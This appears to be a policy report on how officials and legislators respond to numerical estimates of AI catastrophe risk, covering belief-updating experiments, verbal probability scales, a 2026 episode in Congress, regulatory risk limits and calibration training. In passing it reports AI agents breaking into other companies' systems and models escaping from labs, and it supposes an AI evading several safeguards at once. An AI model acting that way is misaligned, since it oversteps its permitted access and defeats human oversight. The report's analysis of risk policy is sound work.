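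The experimenters randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected, and how wide the results' confidence intervals were. People gave more weight to good news. The odds that they moved more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high when the results were better than expected. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the interval, although that finding was weaker and often not statistically significant. Policymakers showed these biases about as much as researchers did, but their starting beliefs were more optimistic and more confident, even though they knew less about the programmes.

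The effects of the two biases accumulate over time. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six new studies, a typical participant's estimate of the programme's effect would be 9% higher, and their range of uncertainty 31% narrower, than those of an unbiased person who started with the same beliefs.

Participants didn't ignore precision completely. In another part of the study, they divided a real sum of money between cash payments, school meals and more research. Those who saw wider intervals for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. Participants also made better use of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent interval. Mayors in Brazil seem to understand sample sizes too. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that they valued larger studies more and changed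 their beliefs after learning the results.

A p(doom) estimate has no sample size, so officials would have to judge its reliability in some other way. If they neglect precision, a 10% estimate based on a hunch could influence them almost as much as one based on years of evidence. Lohn's triplets are meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The preference for good news might also lead officials to give more weight to the expert who says 0.1%. But the good news in Vivalt and Coville's study was about school enrolment, and people may react differently to dangers. Viscusi's study found that people give more weight to the higher of two conflicting risk estimates.

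### Numbers or words in a briefing

Much of what officials read about uncertain threats contains no numbers. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists now use verbal scales that give each phrase an agreed range of probabilities. Under the US intelligence rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), "likely" means a probability between 55% and 80%. British intelligence has a similar "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, has its own scale. The table shows the phrases each scale uses for low probabilities.

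| Scale | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | No phrase, because the lowest band starts at 1% | "Remote" (1–5%) or "very unlikely" (5–20%) | "Very unlikely" (5–20%) |
| British intelligence | "Remote chance" (up to about 5%) | "Remote chance" (up to about 5%) | "Highly unlikely" (about 10–20%) |
| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) | "Extremely unlikely" (0–5%) | "Very unlikely" (0–10%) |

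Neither intelligence scale reliably separates 0.1% from 5%. An American analyst who believed the chance was one in a thousand would probably write "remote" or "almost no chance", the two phrases for the 1–5% band. The IPCC's lowest band separates them, but it covers both one in a thousand and one in a million.

All three scales put 0.1% and 10% in different bands, so an official who knows the scale can tell which risk is larger, but the phrases give little idea of how much larger. Few readers would guess that a "very unlikely" catastrophe could be a hundred times as likely as a "remote" one. The two phrases also sound equally reassuring, and a reader who takes in only the gist might conclude that neither catastrophe will happen.

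In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) report survey experiments in which national security professionals considered proposals for risky action. Participants read assessments that expressed the probabilities in either numbers or words. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering further information. Some people in national security defend vague language because they fear that numbers would make decision-makers overconfident, but the experiments found the opposite.

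The critics were partly right about the people who make the estimates. Using numbers made participants more overconfident when they assessed probabilities themselves, especially the participants who were initially least accurate. So although receiving numerical estimates may make officials more careful, producing them may have the opposite effect.

For AI, it isn't obvious which choice the extra caution would favour. An official might see either continued development or a costly pause as the risky action. The experiments also compared two ways of expressing a probability, not a small probability with a large one. They give some reason to put figures in a briefing on AI, but they don't show that officials would respond to the difference between 0.1% and 10%.

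### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether forecasters can make finer distinctions than verbal scales allow, such as between 1% and 3%. If they can't, verbal scales do little harm. The study used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The researchers rounded each numerical forecast to the middle of the band that a phrase would cover, then compared its accuracy with the original's. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the bands that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on a particular scoring method.

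The scoring method matters a good deal for small probabilities, though. The Brier score, the usual measure in such tournaments, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true probability is p and a forecaster reports q instead, the average penalty rises by (q − p)². Suppose an editor rounds a forecast of 0.1% to 3%, the middle of the lowest US band, and a forecast of 10% to 12.5%, the middle of the next one.

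| Original forecast | After rounding | Overstated by a factor of | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 30 | 0.0008 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |

The two errors are almost equally trivial by the Brier score, but the logarithmic score, which depends on the ratio between probabilities, penalizes the first more than eight times as heavily as the second. Decisions about a catastrophe also depend on that ratio. A policy that breaks even at a probability of 1% isn't worth adopting at 0.1%, but it would seem worth adopting after the editor had rounded the figure to 3%. Rounding 10% to 12.5% wouldn't change the decision.

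Even this very large set of forecasts can't show how well anyone judges a one-in-a-thousand risk. According to Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, the tournament had about 500 questions, most of which resolved within months. If each event had had a probability of 0.1%, most likely none would have happened, and forecasters who said 0.01% would then have scored slightly better than those who correctly said 0.1%.

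Access to classified information doesn't seem to make up for imprecise judgement. Paal reports that the best forecasts in the tournament were about 34% more accurate than a prediction market whose traders were US intelligence analysts with such access. In a later Norwegian tournament with 1,375 participants, the best forecasters also beat defence researchers who had access to classified information. The Norwegian questions looked 521 days ahead on average, while most p(doom) estimates cover decades.

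### Officials and the probability of an AI catastrophe

No published study appears to have asked legislators or officials for a numerical probability of AI catastrophe, or to have shown them different probabilities at random and compared the policies they chose. The existing experiments can only suggest what such a study might find.

Toma and Bell's method would suit this question well. An official might be asked to assess a $3 trillion policy that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, counting only the 340 million or so Americans alive today. If that risk is 0.1%, the policy saves 34,000 lives in expectation, and if it is 10%, the policy saves 3.4 million. An impact calculator would show a cost of about $88 million per life saved at the lower estimate and $880,000 at the higher one. If a life is valued at $10 million, the policy is far too expensive at the lower estimate but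 well worth its cost at the higher one.

Suppose the official gets the first valuation exactly right, and the elasticities from the programme experiment also apply to probabilities. When p(doom) rises to 10%, the official's valuation increases by a factor of 4.6 to about $1.6 trillion, so they still reject the policy. The valuation rises to about $3.9 trillion with the impact calculator and about $5.1 trillion with the two cases side by side, so the official accepts the policy with either aid. A policy costing $1 trillion would not reveal the problem, because the official would reject it at 0.1% and accept it at 10% even without an aid. To run the test, researchers would need a list of costs that goes much higher than Toma and Bell's, which stopped at $1 billion.

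## Numerical risk estimates in legislation and regulation

No experiment has given legislators different estimates of AI risk, but in September 2026 a single estimate of more than 10% reached the US Congress within a few days. Dozens of members called for urgent action, and none of those quoted in the main press reports mentioned the number. Officials who deal with nuclear reactors, airliners and asteroids respond differently to small and large probabilities, using tools that are mostly missing for AI.

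### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity to speak out (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Coxon wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. He added, in a passage broadcast by the television station TPT, that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public p(doom) figures may be too low.

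Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon and added a probability of more than 10% within the next decade. According to Cove's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*, he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, but did not give a probability.

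Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

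Kunreuther and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison for their chemical plant because people already know how safe a flight should feel. But it wouldn't help anyone tell a 10% risk from a 0.1% risk, because passengers would refuse to board at either. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so even a 0.1% chance of a crash on each would mean about 100 crashes a day.

### What Congress did with the 10%

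Most members who called for urgent action were Democrats, though a few were Republicans. The table lists some of the reactions reported by Solender, Cove, BNN Bloomberg (*More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026) and Common Dreams.

| Lawmaker | What they wanted | What they referred to |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Developers' admission that AI could threaten humanity's future |
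| Representative Greg Casar, Democrat | Hearings and passage of the same ban | An "emergency" |
| Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Action by Congress | Researchers resigning, models escaping from labs and companies racing ahead |
| Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat | For Washington to "wake up" | The risks of AI |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | A special session on AI | The future of the United States |
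| Representative Nathaniel Moran, Republican | "Prudent" policymaking | The need for AI to flourish |
| A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, unnamed | A select committee on AI | Coxon being "wrong" |

All of them responded to the possibility of a catastrophe or to the people warning of it. None repeated Hubinger's 10% estimate or argued that a risk of that size called for a stronger response than a smaller one. President Trump, by contrast, said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction.

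The unnamed Democrat, the top member of their party on a committee, came closest to discussing the size of the claim, telling Solender that people who bring them "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Since Coxon gave no probability, the lawmaker may have been reacting to the outcome or the date. But the comment raises the possibility that a higher estimate could have less influence than a lower one because officials trust its source less. For an official who would otherwise consider the risk zero, a 10% estimate would have less influence than a 0.1% estimate only if the official trusted its source less than a hundredth as much.

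Several of the proposals came before the number, so they can't have been a response to it. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that the only bill with a chance before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already drafting. Cruz described it as a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", whereas Hubinger's estimate was largely about superintelligent AI that nobody can control.

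The timetable didn't change much either. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

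This record can't show whether Congress is sensitive to probability, because nobody observed how the same members would have reacted if Hubinger had written 0.1%. The post might have attracted little attention, in which case the higher number did much to get the warning heard. Or an insider's resignation might have caused the same alarm with any number, or none. AI agents had also broken into outside systems shortly before, which gave lawmakers a separate reason to worry.

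Politicians also seldom put probabilities in short public statements, so the number may have influenced some of them without appearing in what they wrote. A member who thinks any risk above one in 10,000 is intolerable would have no reason to mention that this risk was 10%.

A similar dispute followed in October, when Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". WFMD's *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026) reported that some senators demanded regulation and others called the warning fear-mongering. The headline describes a split between sceptical Republicans and alarmed Democrats. The September polls also showed a party divide.

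### From "within the next decade" to "by 2030"

Coxon gave a deadline of "by the end of the decade", or roughly 2030, without a probability. Hubinger gave a probability for "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036.

The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, is a fair paraphrase of Coxon. So is *The Guardian*'s headline, which, as listed by the aggregator AInauten, referred to a researcher's warning "of human extinction by 2030". Writers such as Shendruk introduced the error by attaching Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date.

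If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years implies about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so the combined version more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger didn't say how the risk was spread over the decade, so 4.4% is only an illustration, but nothing in his post supports 10% by 2030.

Other retellings changed the probability or its conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into 10% and added that this was the risk without proper safeguards. A 10% risk without safeguards is only a 5% risk overall if there is an even chance that proper safeguards will be in place and they remove the danger completely. In a Chinese account, *研究人员语出惊人，业内同僚加以论证，多位美国议员回应“AI失控”言论*, 刘 (2026) reported that AI developers believe the technology *will* cause human extinction before 2030. This turned the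 possibility in Coxon's statement into a near-certainty, although the article gave Hubinger's figure and deadline correctly.

The only claim that appeared in every retelling was that people who build AI think it might kill everyone. Lawmakers responded to that claim, as fuzzy-trace theory would predict if people remember the gist of a warning but not the exact figure.

### Probabilities in bills and official reports

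At least one 2026 bill contains a p(doom). In the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders quotes Hinton's belief that there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping humanity out. The quote is in a list of remarks by ten prominent people. Most of the remarks are about lost jobs or the scale of the technology, and only Hinton's gives a probability of extinction.

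The parts of the bill that would have legal force contain no probability. They would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including large ones above 20 megawatts, until Congress passes laws on several subjects. One must require the government to review AI products before release to ensure that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". The bill doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of such a threat, so Sanders could have proposed the same moratorium if Hinton had said 0.1%.

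The quotation also omits the time frame. Common Dreams reports that Hinton was estimating the risk within three decades. At a constant yearly risk, 10–20% over 30 years is about 3.5–7.2% over ten. Hinton's estimate is therefore lower than Hubinger's, even though "10 to 20 percent" sounds higher than "more than 10%".

Sanders had also used the figure at an event in the Capitol in April 2026, when he asked four computer scientists from the United States and China whether Hinton was exaggerating (transcript in Pekingnology). All four thought he wasn't, and Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Nobody on the panel defended a figure near 0.1%, so senators couldn't learn from the event what difference a low estimate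 should make.

According to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary defines banned systems by their capabilities and gives no probability of catastrophe. Such a ban makes sense if the risk from any such system is above the break-even point. The sponsors evidently think it is, but they don't say what that point is.

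In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the government to obtain expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024. It emphasised that AI could amplify other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The assessment did not bring an official p(doom) into general use.

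Another 2024 report, which the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, does contain figures. Gladstone informally asked people at leading AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible" effects that year, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident happened, but those answers implied an 80–96% chance of a year without one, so its absence is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high.

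Official statements that the risk is low tend to use words rather than numbers. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science wrote that it couldn't rule out an existential threat from AI, but that many experts thought the likelihood very low. In 2024 a House of Lords committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. In British intelligence assessments "highly likely" means about 80–90%. On that scale, the committee's statement leaves a 10–20% chance of catastrophe within a decade, which is compatible with Hubinger's warning. The committee probably meant something much lower, but readers can't confirm that from its wording.

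### The case against using the estimates at all

Lawmakers might be right to ignore numerical estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard.

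They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no other kind of event is similar enough to use instead. The second is to derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. The third is subjective judgement. Shendruk quotes their conclusion that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

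Shendruk adds that averaging many such guesses doesn't help, because it only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers" into one. In their paper on the 2023 survey of AI experts, the researchers similarly acknowledged signs that their respondents were not accurate forecasters across the questions asked. A good forecasting record on other questions is also limited evidence of accuracy here, because the usual scoring rule barely penalises errors about very small risks.

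One reply is that governments still make a judgement about the risk when they refuse to state it. The hypothetical policy from the start of this discussion costs 1 unit and breaks even at a risk of 1%. A government that rejects it because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 1%, and it has no better evidence for that than the forecasters have for 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. In aviation and medicine, the manufacturer bears that burden instead. Much of the dispute is about who should bear it when nobody can measure the danger, and a better forecast wouldn't resolve that.

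A second reply is that an unreliable estimate can still settle some decisions. Suppose a legislator is willing to believe only that the risk lies between 0.1% and 25%.

| Break-even probability of the policy | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Adopt, because the whole range is above it |
| 1% | Unsettled |
| 30% | Reject, because the whole range is below it |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, so they would agree about the first row. The main disagreement is over policies in the middle, such as a long pause, where the difference between 0.1% and 10% matters most. For these policies, I think the critics have the stronger case against relying on any one person's number, but their argument doesn't show that the policies should be rejected.

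The estimates might also justify finding out more. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", yet said members of Congress should know about them because company staff have seen models that the public has not. A hearing takes few resources, so even a small chance that the insiders are right would justify one. Lohn's proposal to report the strength of the evidence next to the probability would also answer part of the objection, because legislators could see how much of the 10% estimate rested on a hunch.

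### Where small differences in probability change the decision

In some other fields, a tenfold difference in a tiny probability routinely changes what officials do. One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying promptly in an accident. In practice, the commission also works with a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year on the probability of damage to the reactor core. With about 95 reactors in the country, that would allow roughly one damaged core a century.

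The commission uses still smaller numbers when a plant's owner wants to change something, such as how often to test a pump. It normally accepts a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million. It accepts an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is below one in 10,000, and it normally refuses larger increases.

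Aircraft certification rules require worse failures to be less likely. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, while a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few of the people on board may be a hundred times as likely. Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faulty systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the one in ten million equally among them.

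We can compare the two AI estimates with the aviation limit by converting them to hourly risks. Spread evenly over the 87,660 hours in a decade, a 10% risk is about 1.2 in a million per hour, and a 0.1% risk is about 1.1 in 100 million. The aviation limit for all system failures together is one in ten million per hour. A regulator who applied it to AI would accept the lower estimate, which is about a ninth of the limit, and reject the higher one, which is 12 times the limit. But aviation regulators had in mind aircraft that carry a few hundred people. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, both estimates would far exceed it for a catastrophe that killed eight billion people.

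National risk registers sort probabilities into broad bands. In its 2023 register, the British government put each hazard into one of five bands according to the chance that a reasonable worst case would happen within the next five years (or two years for deliberate attacks). The two AI estimates would fall three bands apart, in the lowest (below 0.2%) and the second highest (5–25%). The register separates levels of severity less well, because its top category covers everything above 1,000 deaths. Human extinction would therefore get the same impact score as a flood that killed slightly more than 1,000 people. The government listed AI in that edition as a "chronic" risk, so it left AI off the grid of likelihood and impact.

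The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 bears most closely on whether policymakers distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 10% risk. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. International groups of astronomers and space agencies had already agreed on responses that start at a 1% chance of impact, so a 0.1% chance triggers none of them. At 1%, the warning network notifies governments if the object is over 10 metres, and the space agencies start planning a possible mission if it is over 50 metres. At 10%, governments should start preparing on the ground if the object is over 20 metres and the impact is less than 20 years away.

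The chance for 2024 YR4 passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network issued its notice. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% six days later. Such a rise and collapse is normal in these calculations, though it can look like a mistake. Suppose early observations show only that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1% of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If another observation then shows that Earth is not on the line, the chance falls almost to zero.

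| Decision | Response to the smaller probability | Response to the larger probability |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a US reactor, added yearly chance of core damage | Below 1 in a million: normally acceptable | Above 1 in 100,000: normally refused |
| Aircraft fault that could destroy the plane, chance per flight hour | 1 in a billion: acceptable | 1 in 10 million: not acceptable |
| 60-metre asteroid due within 20 years | 0.1%: no formal notice | 10%: notice, mission planning and preparations on the ground |

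### What makes those limits work

These officials compare a calculated probability with a limit set in advance. This is no harder for one in a billion than for one in ten, so they do not need an intuitive sense of small probabilities. The procedure avoids most of the problems in the laboratory experiments, where people had to decide on the spot what a probability meant to them. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to change the limit after seeing the result.

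Engineers cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by observing flights alone, because they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of it. They instead calculate the rate from measurements of how often individual parts fail. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a single fault can disable all three, the systems are not independent, and the true rate could be close to once in 1,000 hours.

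AI has no parts with known failure rates that engineers could combine into a probability of extinction. It is also doubtful that safeguards would fail independently, because an AI system trying to escape control might find a way around several at once. And unlike an asteroid's orbit, the danger doesn't follow known laws that would let researchers use new observations to correct earlier estimates.

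Older fields also have trouble with numerical risk estimates. Nuclear reactors worldwide have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one case per 4,000 years of reactor operation, two and a half times the American limit for core damage, although many of those reactors had different designs and regulators from American ones.

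Officials with a century of aviation data and a clear numerical estimate can still react too weakly, at least when acting on the estimate means grounding a fleet. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency, which had already ordered new instructions for pilots, let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019.

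### Numerical limits for AI

AI companies have also begun to set risk limits in advance, but mostly not as probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless reduced. The companies could choose how to express those thresholds, and nearly all have defined them by what a model can do. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a threshold depends on whether a model could open up new routes to "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework doesn't set a maximum probability of such harm.

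In a letter published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders reminded AI companies of their past promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models' growth outpaced its safety procedures. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model that reached a "critical risk threshold" if it couldn't reduce the danger. Outsiders can't check either promise against a probability. Companies can also change their rules. According to Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, OpenAI rewrote its own after its agents attacked another company's systems.

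European rules come closer to requiring a number. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under the act's accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, companies with the most advanced models must estimate the probability and severity of four kinds of harm, including loss of control. They must also define levels of risk and explain which ones they consider acceptable. But they may express an estimate as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate", and the risk levels must refer to capabilities but need not include risk estimates. A company could therefore comply without stating whether it thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

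American law is similar. California's 2025 act on frontier AI sets the harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". At the federal level, Scribner describes only a voluntary system that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, without a published numerical limit to apply.

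In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose using probabilities indirectly. Companies or regulators would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which AI capabilities would push risk above that level. Day-to-day decisions would depend on the capabilities, which are easier to test.

Suppose, for example, that a government will accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year that somebody uses AI to cause a deadly epidemic, and expects 100 people a year to try. Each attempt can then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. No test can measure that directly, so the developer has to pick a stand-in, such as whether a model can guide a novice through the hardest laboratory step. If the government would accept a one-in-100 chance per year instead, each attempt could have a one-in-10,000 chance of success, and the developer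 could release a more capable model. These numbers would be guesses, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely on them directly yet. But other people could see the guesses and dispute them, which they can't do when a company announces only that a capability is too dangerous.

This method works better for misuse by people than for loss of control, where nobody can count the attempts. Tegmark has nevertheless proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control, which he named the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb. Before the first test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Pearl Buck's 1959 account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated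 figure was slightly lower.

If governments adopted Compton's limit for AI, it would not help them choose between the experts, because a company would exceed it with a p(doom) of either 10% (about 33,000 times the limit) or 0.1% (more than 300 times).

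## Calibration training and low-probability forecasts

A numerical limit on AI risk is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. An hour of training measurably improves forecasters' probability estimates, but researchers have tested this mostly on events that could easily go either way, rather than on events with a one-in-a-thousand chance. There is good evidence that training improves forecasts, less evidence that it improves people's understanding of probabilities, and very little that it changes policy.

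### What trainees do

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 100 events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80 should happen. In calibration training, people answer practice questions, state how confident they are in each answer, and then see how often they were right. Someone who was right only 60% of the time when they said 80% learns to be less confident.

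Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a three-to-four-hour commercial course that combines practice questions with two exercises. In the first, a trainee who says they are 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 80% of the time. Trainees who prefer the wheel are less than 80% sure and should lower their figure. In the second, trainees assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

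The bet could work for p(doom) if it paid out on survival, since nobody could collect winnings after extinction. A person who puts the risk at 10% would compare the bet with a wheel whose losing slice covers 36 degrees. At 0.1%, the slice would cover about a third of a degree, which is hard to see.

Many courses also teach people to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Someone forecasting whether a president will lose office this year would first look at how often presidents in similar positions have lost office, then adjust for the details of the case.

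### How much forecasters improve

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, ran the longest trial. It competed in the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015 and randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, common biases, averaging independent estimates and revising a forecast after new evidence. The trained group's Brier scores were 10% better than the untrained group's in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three.

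Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament, on geopolitical questions that had not been part of the training. But the comparison included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and the team revised the training every year, so the trial can't show how long a single session would help beyond nine months.

Forecasts that people explained with similar past cases were especially accurate. This is discouraging for forecasts about AI, because the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about which past cases are similar. Training can teach both groups to start from a base rate, but not which base rate to use.

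Much shorter training also helped national security officials. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

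A random subset of the officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but both groups still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

### Better judgement or less confidence

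Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to officials becoming more cautious. That helps people who are overconfident, but it can make others worse.

Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course. In one task, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. In the other, they judged whether statements comparing two cities were true and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course and more so afterwards. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not teach analysts to recognise when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the questions may also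 explain some of the change.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts by analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit and found them well calibrated overall. The remaining errors were mostly from underconfidence, so a course that lowered these analysts' confidence further would probably have made their forecasts worse.

Two other studies are more encouraging. Mellers et al. (2014) found that the Good Judgment Project's training improved resolution as well as calibration. Forecasters got better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't, which they could not have done just by being more cautious. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that 153 business students forecast American football games slightly more accurately after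 less than half an hour of general training, which suggests that the skill can carry over to a new subject.

For small probabilities, becoming less confident means moving closer to 50%. When officials think an outcome is unlikely, Friedman advises them to consider putting its chances closer to 40% than to 10%. That is sensible for questions like those in the survey, where statements that officials rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, but it would be a poor rule for rare events. Moving estimates of 0.1% and 10% a tenth of the way towards 50%, as in the example of cognitive uncertainty, shrinks the hundredfold difference between them to less than threefold.

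### A hundredfold error that barely affects the score

Most of these trials measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is 0.001, a forecaster who says 0.01 adds an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to their score. One who says 0.1 adds 0.0098, slightly less than the penalty for saying 60% when the true chance is 70%. That is also less than the 0.017 by which two minutes of reading improved officials' scores. A forecaster could therefore overestimate a rare risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

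The tournaments also avoided rare events on purpose. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the organisers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming true. Questions outside that range would have been too easy, because almost everyone would have got them right. The training gains therefore show that people can learn to tell 30% from 50%, but not that they can learn to tell 0.1% from 1%.

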